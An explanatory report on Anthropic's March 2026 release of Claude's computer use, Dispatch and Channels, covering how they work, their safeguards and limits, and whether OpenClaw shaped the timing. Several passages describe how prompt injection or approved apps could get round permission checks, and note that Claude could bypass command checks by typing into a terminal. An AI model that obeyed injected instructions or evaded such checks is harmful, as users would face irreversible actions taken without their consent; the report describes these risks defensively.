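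He was still weighing how Claude should use a computer. It might take over the user's machine when the user steps away, or have its own, either a separate machine that the user sets up and occasionally checks or one in the cloud. He also worried about privacy, since people are comfortable sharing some things on their computers and very uncomfortable sharing others.

These remarks probably understate how far along Anthropic was. The interview came out about a week before the release, so the feature was presumably close to finished. Rieseberg told the hosts that he avoids hinting at his own unreleased work. When they asked whether users could control Cowork remotely yet, he replied only "Excellent question", and Anthropic released Dispatch soon afterwards.

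Rieseberg was much firmer about keeping Claude on the user's own machine. He argued that Silicon Valley undervalues the local computer, since its engineers would all be using Chromebooks instead of MacBooks if local machines didn't matter. An agent in the cloud needs permission for every service its user relies on, and he didn't have the patience to keep those permissions up to date. Copying the user's browser logins to a server would avoid that work, but he said a bank that sees the same login from two places may lock the account and ask the customer to come to a branch with a passport.

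In April Turck asked whether Cowork's roadmap covered only one month. "Yes, at most," Rieseberg answered. He doubted that anyone could plan an AI product a year ahead, and said Anthropic could now build and compare many versions quickly. He estimated that the company was using a hundred prototypes of various applications internally. Taken literally, a one-month roadmap means that the team committed to the 23 March release no earlier than late February, around the time of the Vercept purchase. The team could have had a prototype much earlier, as it did with Cowork.

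### Dispatch

Rieseberg announced Dispatch on 17 March as "one persistent conversation with Claude that runs on your computer", in a post reproduced in VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Claude Cowork Gets Dispatch* (2026). Users needed Anthropic's own app to write to this conversation from their phones, whereas OpenClaw works through WhatsApp and other chat services.

Suppose a user on the way to work asks for a report based on a spreadsheet on the computer at home. The phone app passes the request to the desktop app, which has to be open on a computer that is awake. The Dispatch agent decides what kind of work this is and starts a session, in Cowork for a report or in Claude Code for programming. It can split a large request into several tasks, each with its own session, but those tasks cannot start more tasks. The conversation never resets, so the user can refer to the report the next day without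 explaining it again.

The phone shows the result instead of each step. If a task needs permission, for example to write a file outside its workspace, Dispatch forwards the request to the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, if the user doesn't answer within ten minutes, Dispatch denies the request and the task continues without that action. Denying the request is the safer default, but a user who misses the notification may return to an incomplete result.

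Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that a message from a phone can now lead to Claude moving or deleting files on a computer that nobody is watching. A manipulated instruction could have effects that are "difficult or impossible to undo". Many users, however, didn't realise how much Dispatch could do. Rieseberg said he received 50 messages a day asking for a button to give Dispatch access to local files, when users only had to ask Claude for the file. The team debated adding a button anyway, just to show people that the ability existed.

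### Claude Code Channels

Anthropic built another way to reach Claude from a phone, this one for programmers. Version 2.1.80 of Claude Code introduced Channels as a research preview, Anthropic's label for an early and unfinished release. Claude News' *Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026) dates that version to 19 March. The next day Thariq, an Anthropic engineer, announced in a post quoted in Cyrus' *What are Claude Code channels?* that users could message Claude Code through Telegram and Discord. Anthropic's general release notes, which cover the other products, don't include Channels.

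A channel is a connector that can push messages into a running session, whereas a connector normally only responds to Claude's requests. To set one up with Telegram, the user creates a bot (an automated Telegram account), copies its secret key into Claude Code and restarts Claude Code with Channels switched on. When the user first writes to the bot, it replies with a pairing code, which the user approves in Claude Code. The user can then restrict the channel to approved senders, so that Claude Code ignores everyone else.

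Claude receives each message in the open session, where it already has the files and conversation, and replies in Telegram. A programmer who has left a long job running can therefore ask how it is going. Messages arrive only while the session is open, so anyone who wants an agent available at all hours has to keep Claude Code running in the background. At first, a session that needed permission for something had to wait until the user returned to the terminal. Version 2.1.81, which *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) dates to 20 March, could forward these requests to the user's phone.

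Channels is the most similar of these products to OpenClaw's chat interface, and both use a pairing code for new senders. It came out about eight weeks after OpenClaw became famous and three days before the desktop release. But users still had to install a plugin and run terminal commands to set it up, so it did little to help the people Rieseberg had seen struggling with Claude Code over the holidays.

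## 23 March 2026: what Anthropic released and how it works

Three days after announcing Channels for programmers, Anthropic released computer use to subscribers who might never have used a terminal. It called the feature a research preview and said at launch that complex tasks sometimes need a second try.

### Terms of the release

Computer use came with the Pro and Max subscriptions and worked inside Claude Cowork and Claude Code. VentureBeat listed Pro at $17 a month and up, while AppleInsider listed it at $20, presumably because annual subscribers get a discount. Max cost $100 or $200 a month. Briefly's *I let Claude AI control my Mac, and it worked flawlessly*, which summarises a ZDNET test, reports that the feature was not available on the Free, Team or Enterprise plans.

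At first, computer use worked only on macOS. Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* reported on launch day that the feature would start there, and The Decoder dates the Windows version to 3 April. Anthropic's announcement is still dated 23 March but now lists Windows too, so Anthropic must have edited it after launch. At launch, the feature also worked only through the desktop app, and Anthropic brought it to Claude Code in the terminal the following week.

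Computer use requires changing only a few settings, although VentureBeat concluded that there was nothing to configure. Ryan Donegan, who handles communications for Anthropic, told reporters, "Download the app and it uses what's already on your machine." According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, computer use stays off until the user turns it on in the settings. macOS then requires two permissions. "Accessibility" lets Claude click, type and scroll, and "Screen Recording" lets it see the screen.

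The Decoder also reported that Anthropic built the feature partly on technology from Vercept. It cited Vercept co-founder Kiana Ehsani as saying that her team shipped its first product less than four weeks after joining Anthropic, which fits the release date. This report is better evidence of a contribution from Vercept than Turck's remark to Rieseberg.

### Connector, browser, screen

If Claude has no connector for a job, it tries the Chrome browser through Anthropic's extension, then the rest of the screen. In Claude Code, it can also run a command if that would do the job.

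Anthropic's help page for the feature, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, gives the example of Slack, where fetching messages through the connector "takes seconds", but finding them on the screen takes much longer and leads to more mistakes.

If a user wants a summary of yesterday's messages in three Slack channels, Claude can use the connector to request them by channel and date and get them back as text. If it uses the screen instead, it has to open Slack, find and open each channel, scroll back to yesterday and read the messages from screenshots. If that takes 20 screenshots, the images alone use 20,000 to 36,000 tokens, and Claude has to stop and check the screen after almost every step. It may scroll past a message or click on the wrong channel. It also sees the rest of the Slack window, including the names of unrelated private conversations.

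In the current desktop app, Anthropic reinforces this order with fixed limits on what Claude can do in each kind of program. Through screen control, Claude can look at a web browser but can't click in it. In a terminal or code editor, it can click and scroll but not type. In most other programs it can click, scroll and type. Users can't change these limits. To fill in a web form, Claude therefore needs the Chrome extension or the desktop app's built-in browser. To run a command, it needs its own command tool, where other checks apply. Without the limit on terminals, Claude could bypass those checks by typing the command into a terminal window.

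That leaves programs that Claude can't reach any other way, such as control panels for hardware and a company's in-house tools. Anthropic's launch examples were broader and included preparing a briefing while the user is on the train, changing and testing code, and keeping a 3D-printing project on schedule. The printing project probably needs screen control most, since Claude can usually use connectors to prepare a briefing, and Claude Code can already edit and test code with commands.

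### A session on the screen

Before Claude controls an app, it asks the user for permission in a prompt that lists the app, and the user chooses "Allow for this session" or "Deny". Claude can request several apps at once, for example when it has to copy last month's totals from an old accounting package into a report in another program.

The harness then hides the user's other windows and starts the loop of screenshots and clicks. It shrinks each screenshot before sending it to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which describes the terminal version. A screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro goes from 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887, slightly larger than the formula in the developer documentation would give. The user can't change this size, so if the figures in the accounting package are too small for Claude to read, the user has to enlarge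 them in the package itself.

Only one session can control the computer at a time. The first session to use the screen takes a lock and keeps it until the user closes that session, even if its task has already finished. A second session that tries to use the screen gets an error. When Claude has finished, the hidden windows come back.

### The safeguards and their limits

Anthropic's help page correctly states that Claude asks before using each application. *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026), Anthropic's digest for Claude Code users, instead states that computer use "asks before each action". Once a user approves an application, the approval covers everything Claude does in it until the session ends. If the task came from a phone through Dispatch, the approval expires after 30 minutes and Claude has to ask again.

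Rieseberg thought that really safe computer use would probably mean approving every action, but Anthropic chose a much less tiring approach. The prompts are also easier to understand. A lawyer who can't judge a request to install Homebrew can decide whether Claude should have access to the calendar, but still doesn't know what Claude will do there.

Approving some apps also gives Claude access to far more than the app itself. Finder, the Mac's file manager, can open any of the user's files, and System Settings can change how the whole computer works. The prompt shows an extra warning for these apps, but the user can still approve them. An approved app can also open an unapproved one. If Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic says it can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening, and some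 links confirm or cancel something as soon as they open.

Anthropic blocks some apps by default. Its help page lists investment and trading platforms and cryptocurrency apps as examples, although the Claude Code documentation lists trading platforms as apps that Claude can view but not operate. The help page's examples don't include banking or healthcare apps, but Anthropic advises users to keep Claude out of them, which users can do by adding them to a personal blocklist. Claude's requests to use apps on that list fail automatically. Users have to think of the right apps in advance, and Claude may still affect a blocked app through one they have allowed. The terminal version has no blocklist.

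Anthropic has also trained Claude to avoid certain actions in any app, including trading stocks, entering sensitive data and collecting images of people's faces. This protects users in apps that nobody thought to block, but only if the model recognises the situation and behaves as trained. Anthropic says these guardrails "aren't absolute" and tells users not to rely on them instead of blocking an app.

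The user can stop Claude at any time. In the terminal version, a notification appears when Claude starts using the computer, and pressing Esc interrupts it. The harness intercepts the key press, so a prompt injection can't use Esc to close a warning on the screen. But stopping Claude doesn't bring back an email it has already sent, and the user has to notice a problem before stopping it. Anthropic recommended using the feature with Dispatch, so many users would be away from their computers while Claude worked. If Claude opened the wrong file, a user on a phone would usually learn of it from the result instead of seeing it happen.

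To detect prompt injection, Anthropic added a system that scans Claude's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text and images, for signs that it has met an attack. In principle, this could catch an attack whose wording no text filter would recognise, because the scan also depends on how the model processes the words. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't publish a detection rate or explain what the system does when it finds something. It warned that "threats are constantly evolving" and told users to begin with apps they trust.

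### Outside the virtual machine

Claude's computer use does not run in a sandbox. Anthropic's help page states that it "has no sandbox between Claude and your applications", and VentureBeat reported in launch week that it runs outside Cowork's virtual machine. Times of AI incorrectly reported that Claude moved the cursor and opened programs "all within a sandboxed environment", an understandable mistake, since Cowork did run its commands inside a virtual machine.

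Outside the virtual machine, a wrong click in the user's mail program may send a real message under the user's name. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude clicks and types without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. For example, Cowork always asks before it permanently deletes a file, but once the user has allowed an app, Claude can press its delete button without a separate prompt. Claude's training may then be the only safeguard.

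SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026) suggested that the feature probably ran on OpenClaw, but offered no evidence. Anthropic's documentation describes computer use as a built-in part of its own software.

### What Claude sees

Because Claude works from screenshots, it can read anything visible in the apps it is using. Hiding the other windows reduces what it sees, but the approved app may contain a lot of private material. If Claude opens the mail program to find one invoice, it also sees the senders and subject lines of nearby messages. Some of that information belongs to other people, who haven't agreed to let Claude see it. Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files and apps before they start.

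The company also strongly advises against using the feature for:

- financial accounts or investments
- legal documents or contracts
- medical or health information
- apps that contain other people's personal information

Taken literally, the last item rules out most mail, chat and calendar programs, yet Anthropic suggested in its launch post that users have Claude check their email every morning. The two are consistent only if Claude reads the mail through a connector. A user who hasn't set one up might not realise that Claude now handles the same request by using the screen.

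Anthropic holds users responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf, including purchases and messages. AppleInsider thought the risks outweighed the benefits and advised readers to skip the feature.

### Missing records for companies

VentureBeat found that Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and compliance tools for business customers did not capture Cowork activity. Cowork kept its conversation history on each user's computer. Anthropic advised against using Cowork for tasks covered by American health-privacy rules or for regulated work in government and finance.

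Business plans didn't include computer use, so the gap in the official logs concerned the rest of Cowork. But an employee could still pay for a Pro subscription and run Claude on an office Mac. The employer would then have no central record of what Claude had done, and the Mac's own records might not help much either. A user posting as NomanInnov8 pointed out that when the agent uses the same mouse, keyboard and screen as the person, the usual traces won't show which of them acted. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, saw the resemblance as an advantage, telling SiliconANGLE that Claude's ability to "act just like you" made it more trustworthy.

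Claude does leave detailed traces on the computer. Pluto Security examined the desktop app's log files and found the user's messages, the model's reasoning and a full transcript of its tool use, all in plain text. These logs could help an investigator who has the machine, but other programs on the computer could read them too. They also didn't show whether an instruction came from the phone or the desktop. Some transcripts remained after the user deleted the session.

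Anthropic has since closed part of the gap by extending its compliance tools to Cowork sessions on the web and on phones, and by letting administrators send a stream of Cowork events to their own monitoring software. As of November 2026, Team and Enterprise customers still didn't have computer use.

### The MacStories test

The most widely repeated figure about the release, that it worked about half the time, comes from John Voorhees of the Apple news site MacStories, who used his iPhone to try 13 tasks on a Mac Studio. VentureBeat presented his results as the first hands-on test of Claude's computer use and said he published them on the day of the announcement.

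Voorhees tested Dispatch before computer use came out on 23 March. MacStories' *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork* says Anthropic launched Dispatch "today", which dates the article to 17 March. He described what he was controlling as a "sandboxed Cowork session". Claude could search files and use connectors, but it couldn't yet control the screen.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a screenshot containing specific words | Succeeded |
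| Find screenshots of the Shortcuts app | Partly: found images with "shortcuts" in the file name |
| Open the Shortcuts app | Failed |
| Summarise the latest note in Notion, a note-taking service | Succeeded |
| Send a screenshot through iMessage | Failed |
| List the notes saved in Notion that day | Succeeded |
| List unfinished tasks in Todoist, a to-do app | Failed: authorisation error |
| Add a web address to Notion | Succeeded |
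| Summarise the latest email | Succeeded |
| Show the screenshot from the first task again | Succeeded |
| List open Terminal sessions | Failed |
| Show a food order in the active Safari tab | Failed |
| Get the address of the active Safari tab with AppleScript, Apple's automation language | Failed |

Six tasks succeeded, six failed and one partly worked, which was the basis for Voorhees's "50/50 shot". He found Dispatch slow and not good enough to rely on away from his desk, but called it a step in the right direction.

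Claude did well at finding files and reading from services such as Notion. Five of its six failures involved operating or looking into a program on the Mac (Shortcuts, Messages, Terminal and, twice, Safari). The sixth was a problem with Todoist's authorisation. Anthropic released computer use to handle tasks like those first five. With control of the screen, Claude could presumably have opened Shortcuts and read the food order from a screenshot of Safari. So the test shows why Dispatch needed screen control, but it doesn't measure how well screen control worked. Times of AI repeated the 50/50 figure as a measure of reliability on "complex tasks", although opening an app is a very simple task.

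There was less evidence on the feature itself. According to Briefly's summary, a ZDNET reviewer let Claude control a Mac and reported that it worked "flawlessly" apart from two minor issues, but this was one person's experience with a few chosen tasks. The Decoder was more doubtful, because earlier products that controlled only a browser, including OpenAI's Operator, hadn't been reliable enough to catch on. Controlling a whole desktop is harder and gives attackers more targets.

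### Early complaints about usage limits

Claude subscriptions limit usage, and some subscribers found that the new features used up their allowance quickly. VentureBeat quoted one person on the $200 plan who complained that Dispatch was "eating my quota like crazy", with a single prompt taking 10% of the allowance. Anthropic had warned that agent tasks use more than ordinary chat because Claude may split a job among several agents, each making its own tool calls.

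The complaint was about Dispatch, and the subscriber didn't say whether Claude had been using the screen. Screenshots would add to usage, since each one counts as input. Another user pointed out that Claude Code on the Mac could try to read several large PDF files at once without checking their combined size. If the total exceeded 20 megabytes, the whole request failed.

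## Whether OpenClaw set the timing of the release

Anthropic released computer use on the Monday after GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, where OpenClaw had been the centre of attention. Many reporters saw the release as a reaction to OpenClaw's success, and the order of events makes that plausible. It is harder to show that Anthropic would have released the feature later, or not at all, if OpenClaw had never existed.

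### The week before the release

In *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities*, published on 21 March, Vanian (2026) pointed out that the technology industry had not heard of OpenClaw three months earlier. By 11 March people were queuing at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing to get it onto their laptops. At GTC, from 16 to 19 March, Nvidia ran a "build-a-claw" event where its experts helped visitors set up an OpenClaw agent and give it a name and a personality. NVIDIA (2026) promoted OpenClaw there as "the fastest-growing open source project in history".

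On 17 March Jim Cramer, host of CNBC's Mad Money, interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the conference. Cramer brought up both OpenClaw and the comparison with ChatGPT, according to the transcript (CNBC, 2026). He recalled that Huang had once told him ChatGPT would be big, and suggested that OpenClaw "could be the next thing". Huang replied, "This is definitely the next ChatGPT." He had just called OpenClaw the most successful open-source project in human history and said it was released "a few weeks ago", although Steinberger had published the first version almost four months earlier.

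Nvidia stood to gain from OpenClaw's success. When Cramer asked how people would use it, Huang said he would get a small computer, naming Nvidia's DGX Spark, and added that OpenClaw could also run in the cloud. Agents need a lot of computing power because they call a language model at every step, and many of those models run on Nvidia chips. Huang said revenue from the agent products he had just announced would add to the trillion dollars in orders and forecasts he had presented for Nvidia's main chip systems. Later, when Cramer asked why Nvidia's shares were stuck at $183, Huang listed OpenClaw among the reasons for the company's accelerating growth.

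Huang also listed Anthropic, which had started using Nvidia's hardware the year before, so Nvidia could make money from a successful Claude agent as well as from OpenClaw. His remark shows how eager Nvidia was to sell computing for agents, but it is weak evidence of OpenClaw's quality or prospects.

Nvidia announced NemoClaw the same week. Small (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Says This App Is ‘The Next ChatGPT’*, called it Nvidia's enterprise version of OpenClaw. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac*, NemoClaw makes OpenClaw easier to set up and adds security controls. Businesses had reason to want those controls, since a February study by Koi Security, cited in *Future Proof with AI* from Harvard's D3 Institute, found that 12% of the skills in OpenClaw's marketplace were malicious.

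Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, offered its own agents instead. It had launched an agent system called Perplexity Computer on 25 February. At its first developer conference, it announced a version for businesses and previewed Personal Computer, which runs on a Mac and has access to the user's files. Perplexity presented its products as more secure than OpenClaw. Of the products announced around that time, Personal Computer was probably the most similar to Anthropic's, but subscribers could use Anthropic's feature on the day it was announced.

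Axios grouped these products and concluded that Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others were "fast-tracking" agents that would make OpenClaw's abilities more acceptable to businesses. Its example from Anthropic was Dispatch, released the week before, and the article didn't mention computer use. Axios quoted Gael Breton, a co-founder of the marketing company Authority Hacker, who called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups", but it didn't quote anyone from Anthropic on whether the company had sped up its work. Axios's description also fits computer use poorly, because Anthropic left the feature out of its Team and Enterprise plans.

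### What reporters inferred

CNBC opened its 24 March report by stating that Anthropic "looks to create an AI agent that can rival the viral OpenClaw", a line that OODA Loop reproduced. The sentence doesn't attribute this aim to anyone at Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Lets Claude Use Personal Computers to Complete Tasks*, CNBC also noted that OpenClaw had drawn attention to agents and that both products run on the user's own device. Both points are accurate, but neither is evidence of why Anthropic chose March. CNET more cautiously described the release as an apparent effort to compete.

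Other outlets were comparing the products. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude AI Can Now Use Your Mac While You're Away* called the feature "essentially Anthropic's version of OpenClaw" because of what it did, but noted that Anthropic's version was more locked down. This comparison doesn't imply that OpenClaw influenced the release date. Small (2026), in *You Can Now Let Claude Take Over Your Computer*, called the feature "Anthropic's answer to AI agents like OpenClaw", which could mean a reaction to those agents or just a rival product. HotHardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Ability To Use Your Computer Like A Human* made the weakest claim, that the feature came out "just as" OpenClaw and NemoClaw were taking off.

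Only VentureBeat argued about the timing at any length, writing that "Anthropic's timing is not accidental". It based this on the state of the market. OpenClaw, it said, had shown that people wanted agents to act on their computers and would tolerate rough edges. Other developers had built similar tools, Nvidia had joined in the previous week, and Anthropic was now entering a market that the open-source community had "essentially created". VentureBeat also quoted Anthropic's Ryan Donegan from a press briefing, but only on how little setup the feature needed.

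VentureBeat also overstated how new the market was. It credited OpenClaw and similar tools with turning computer control "from a research curiosity into a product category almost overnight". But in February, GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit* had listed OpenAI's Operator, Google's Project Mariner and Amazon's Nova Act as competing products, along with Microsoft's work on screen control in Windows. *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (Orland, 2026) described Anthropic as joining an "increasingly crowded field" of companies whose agents control the desktop.

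The full headline of Sawers (2026), *How Anthropic is turning Claude into an ‘always-on’ agent*, also includes the phrase "what it learned from OpenClaw". But Sawers writes only that Anthropic's direction "can be seen in the context of OpenClaw", and cites nobody at the company describing a lesson.

Some reports also got OpenClaw's ownership wrong. exchange4media's *Anthropic enables Claude to operate computers and perform tasks* referred to "OpenAI's OpenClaw demonstration", and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic eyes its own version of OpenClaw*, wrote that OpenAI had acquired the platform. OpenAI had hired Steinberger, but he had said the project would move to a foundation. The mistake matters for the question of timing because it makes a response to OpenClaw look like a response to OpenAI, when Anthropic could have been worried about either one without the other.

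### What Anthropic's staff said

Anthropic's announcement of 23 March doesn't mention OpenClaw. In it, Anthropic says it was sharing the feature early "because we want to learn where it works and where it falls short", as it had done with Cowork. This explains why the company was willing to release something unfinished, but not why it did so in March.

Rieseberg's launch posts, as quoted by Sawers, were about the feature itself. He suggested having Claude click through an old app the user wanted to automate, or help debug an app the user was writing. He also warned that Claude would be "much slower than a human". When a Latent Space host brought up OpenClaw, Rieseberg didn't comment on it.

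Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, came closer to acknowledging OpenClaw's influence. In an interview published on 3 April, Jones asked him whether customers wanted Anthropic to make its own version of OpenClaw, and Smith said they were asking for one. He declined to detail the product roadmap but described features that people had found useful, including having "a whole bunch of agents" working on a desktop that the user controls from a phone.

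This is good evidence that OpenClaw had affected what Anthropic's customers wanted, and that a senior executive knew it. But Smith spoke eleven days after the release, and he didn't say when customers had started asking or whether their requests had changed any release date. Jones also took his example as a reference to Dispatch, which came out before screen control. She wrote that Anthropic had "rushed" to release Dispatch, but nothing in Smith's answers supports that word. She still expected Anthropic to introduce "a more direct OpenClaw competitor" or build more of OpenClaw's features into its products, so she evidently didn't think the March releases were Anthropic's full response to OpenClaw.

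### Explanations for the March date

Apart from OpenClaw's popularity, at least four developments could have led Anthropic to release computer use when it did. Each would probably have produced a somewhat different sequence of events.

| Possible cause | What one would expect | Relevant date |
|---|---|---|
| Demand seen in December | Products for non-programmers from January, whatever competitors did | Cowork, 12 January |
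| Better models | A release once Claude could operate a screen well enough | Sonnet 4.6, February |
| Purchase of Vercept | A screen-control product soon after the team arrived | Purchase announced 25 February |
| Rivalry with OpenAI | Faster releases after OpenAI committed to personal agents | Altman's post, 15 February |
| OpenClaw's popularity | New features after late January, especially ones its users valued | Fame in the second half of January |

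Rieseberg told Latent Space that people had been using Claude Code to manage expenses, fill out receipts and organise their notes, and that Anthropic "wanted to capitalize on that". This demand explains well why Anthropic built Cowork. OpenClaw is very unlikely to have created the December demand, because it was still little known then.

It explains the March release less well. The people Rieseberg had noticed wanted to use Claude Code without a terminal, and Cowork already let them do that. But he had also thought about screen control. He wanted to give Claude its own cursor, and he dated that idea to "when we initially started working on cowork", which was early January at the latest, before most people had heard of OpenClaw. He was recalling this in March, and turning an idea into a product takes much more work. Still, the team didn't need OpenClaw to get the idea of letting Claude use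 the mouse.

Better models may explain the timing. When it announced the Vercept purchase, Anthropic said Sonnet 4.6 was approaching human-level performance at navigating complex spreadsheets and filling in web forms across several browser tabs. The OSWorld scores of older Claude models suggest that an earlier release would have been much less useful to ordinary subscribers.

Model quality explains why the feature came out in 2026 and not 2024, but not why it came out in March. Claude's scores rose gradually, so Anthropic could have judged an earlier model good enough for a research preview, or waited for a later one.

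Anthropic's purchase of Vercept is the explanation that fits the release date most closely. Vercept was to close its desktop agent, Vy, on 25 March, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic acquires computer-use AI startup Vercept*. GeekWire reported that the founders suggested Anthropic's Claude tools as an alternative in their message to Vy users. Claude had no comparable feature for ordinary subscribers on the day of the purchase, but it had one by 23 March, two days before Vy was due to close.

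The match may be a coincidence, since 30 days is a common notice period. But Vercept could clearly have helped with the product, because it had built its own model for understanding what is on a screen and turning instructions into on-screen actions. Vercept said the model outperformed those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tests of finding the right item on a screen. Ehsani said her team shipped its first product within four weeks of joining, which is direct evidence that the team worked on the release.

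On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude’s computer use features* (2026) suggested that the purchase might have been partly a response to OpenClaw. If so, the negotiations would have been quick, because OpenClaw had been famous for only about five weeks. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement when the talks began, but if they began before mid-January, OpenClaw's fame can't have prompted them. Ehsani wrote that Vercept had plenty of money and a successful product when the chance to join Anthropic came up, so the company wasn't being forced to sell.

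Rivalry with OpenAI may explain the timing. OpenAI hired Steinberger five weeks before Anthropic's release, which gave Anthropic enough time to react. But OpenAI hired him because he had made OpenClaw, so this explanation also depends partly on OpenClaw.

VentureBeat also pointed to a Reuters report, published the day before the release, that OpenAI was courting private equity firms in an "enterprise turf war with Anthropic". Competition for business customers would be a poor reason to release a feature that business plans didn't include. The release could still have helped Anthropic's reputation with those customers, and people who paid for their own subscriptions might have asked for the feature at work.

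The publicity OpenClaw received at GTC came too late to start the project. Anthropic released Dispatch on the day of Huang's interview, and released computer use, with all its safeguards, six days later. If Anthropic already had a prototype, it might have moved the announcement forward by a few days, but it is very unlikely to have begun the feature that week.

OpenClaw's growth since January is a more plausible influence. Scheduled tasks, Dispatch, Channels and computer use all came out within two months of OpenClaw becoming famous, and the last three came out within a week of each other. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to respond. The headline of Vanian's article described a concern that OpenClaw would turn AI models into commodities, interchangeable goods that customers choose mainly by price. OpenClaw users could already replace Claude with a cheaper model and keep the same agent.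 If people became attached to an agent that Anthropic didn't make, Anthropic would risk becoming just one of several suppliers. Its own desktop agent would give them a reason to stay with Claude.

The pattern is strongest for features other than screen control. If Anthropic had wanted to match what made OpenClaw popular, Dispatch, Channels and scheduled tasks would have been better places to start. Computer use made Dispatch more useful, but Anthropic had been working on computer use for developers since 2024.

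OpenClaw came out before Cowork, but Axios reported that Cowork's "big splash", particularly among industry insiders, drew more users to OpenClaw. Axios gave no figures, and the GitHub counts can't show why people came. The dates are consistent with this, since OpenClaw became widely known only after Cowork came out. If Axios was right, Anthropic's own product caused part of the popularity that supposedly drove its releases.

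An account's conclusion can therefore depend on where it starts. The newsletter Tahoor, which quotes Steinberger's later accusation that Anthropic had copied popular features, called the timeline "not subtle". Its timeline starts with OpenAI hiring Steinberger in February and continues with Dispatch in March, but it omits Cowork, which came out a month before the hiring. Cowork shows that Anthropic was already building a desktop agent by then. It is still unclear whether OpenClaw sped up that work.

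### What one-month planning allows

The one-month roadmap that Rieseberg described was short enough for Anthropic to respond to OpenClaw, which became famous in January. The team could have watched OpenClaw grow for four weeks, decided in late February to prioritize screen control, and released it on 23 March.

But a team that plans this way could also have reacted to other events in February. Sonnet 4.6 came out, OpenAI hired Steinberger, and Vercept's engineers joined Anthropic with experience of the problem the feature had to solve. The short roadmap isn't evidence for any one of these over the others.

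The speed of the work also doesn't show that Anthropic was in a hurry because of OpenClaw. The team had built Cowork in ten days in early January, when OpenClaw was still little known. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, Rieseberg described fast work as normal at Anthropic. He said that an engineer with a good idea once had to wait a month for someone to start on it and another three weeks for the result, but that now he could send back a first version in ten minutes. By that standard, the 26 days between the Vercept purchase and the release was not an unusually short time.

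Of the five explanations for the release date, the Vercept purchase has the best evidence, because someone who took part described shipping the product within weeks. Better models made the release practical, and Anthropic had wanted to offer computer use more widely since 2024. OpenClaw probably made the feature more urgent by late February, given how much attention the project was getting and what Smith said about customers. Neither Rieseberg nor Smith said when Anthropic decided to release computer use to subscribers, so it is unclear how many days or weeks that urgency saved, if any.

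## How the two products compared at launch

In late March 2026, a Mac owner who wanted an agent on their own computer could subscribe to Claude or install OpenClaw. Both could take instructions from a phone, work on the owner's files and reply when finished. In this table, "Claude" means Claude Cowork and Claude Code in the desktop app, with Dispatch and computer use turned on. "OpenClaw" means a standard installation with one owner.

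| | Claude | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Install the app, turn on computer use, grant two macOS permissions | Install Node.js, run a setup command, connect a model and a chat app |
| Operating systems | macOS for computer use (Windows from 3 April) | macOS, Linux, and Windows through a Linux layer |
| Model | Claude only | Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others, including models on the owner's machine |
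| Where the user gives orders | Desktop app, Claude phone app, and Telegram or Discord for Claude Code | WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and others |
| Means of acting | Connectors, commands, Chrome, then mouse and keyboard | Commands, scripts, files and a browser |
| Isolation | Virtual machine for Cowork's commands, none for screen control | None unless the owner sets up a sandbox |
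| Permissions | User approves each app for a session, and Anthropic blocks some apps | Owner sets rules for tools and approves senders |
| Extensions | Connectors, plugins and skills | Plugins and skills, including strangers' skills from ClawHub |
| Unattended work | Scheduled tasks, while the computer is awake and the app is open | Heartbeat every 30 minutes and scheduled jobs, while the Gateway runs |
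| Data location | Files and Cowork history on the computer; Anthropic receives what Claude reads | Files, memory and transcripts on the owner's machine; the model's provider receives what the model reads |
| Price | $17–20 or $100–200 a month | Free software, but the owner pays for the model |

### Setup, cost and control

OpenClaw required version 22 or later of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, according to its introductory page. To set it up, the owner ran a command in the terminal. According to Verified Skill, a third-party guide, Windows users had to run OpenClaw inside WSL2, a Linux system that works within Windows. Claude's screen control was much easier to turn on, but it wasn't available on Linux.

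The free choice of model mattered less in practice than the table suggests. HotHardware described OpenClaw as "usually based on Claude", so many owners evidently chose Anthropic's model over the alternatives. But they could switch models later and, unlike Claude subscribers, do without an AI company altogether. AiCybr, another guide, notes that OpenClaw can work offline through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

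OpenClaw's price is hard to state because it depends on use. At $3 per million tokens, the 4.8 million tokens a day for heartbeats with the full conversation history would cost $14.40, or about $430 a month, before the owner had asked for anything. Heartbeats without the history would cost roughly $9 to $22 a month. A Claude subscriber paid a fixed price and risked running out of allowance instead. (Anthropic changed what it charged for running OpenClaw on Claude in April.)

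Claude asks for permission to use apps, so a user can let it into the calendar and keep it out of the mail program. OpenClaw's rules cover tools and senders. An owner can block a whole group of tools, such as those for running commands, and OpenClaw then doesn't show them to the model. OpenClaw's *Tools*, in a copy from 9 March, lists three settings for command approval: never ask, ask about commands that aren't on an approved list, or always ask. These rules are precise, but they suit someone who knows what a given command does.

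The list of approved senders needs just as much care. In its February security guide, OpenClaw (2026) described the product as a personal assistant with a single trusted operator. If several colleagues can message the same agent in Slack, each can make it run commands with the owner's access, even if they all have private conversations with it. Dispatch avoids this problem by linking one person's phone to that person's own computer, which also means a team can't share it.

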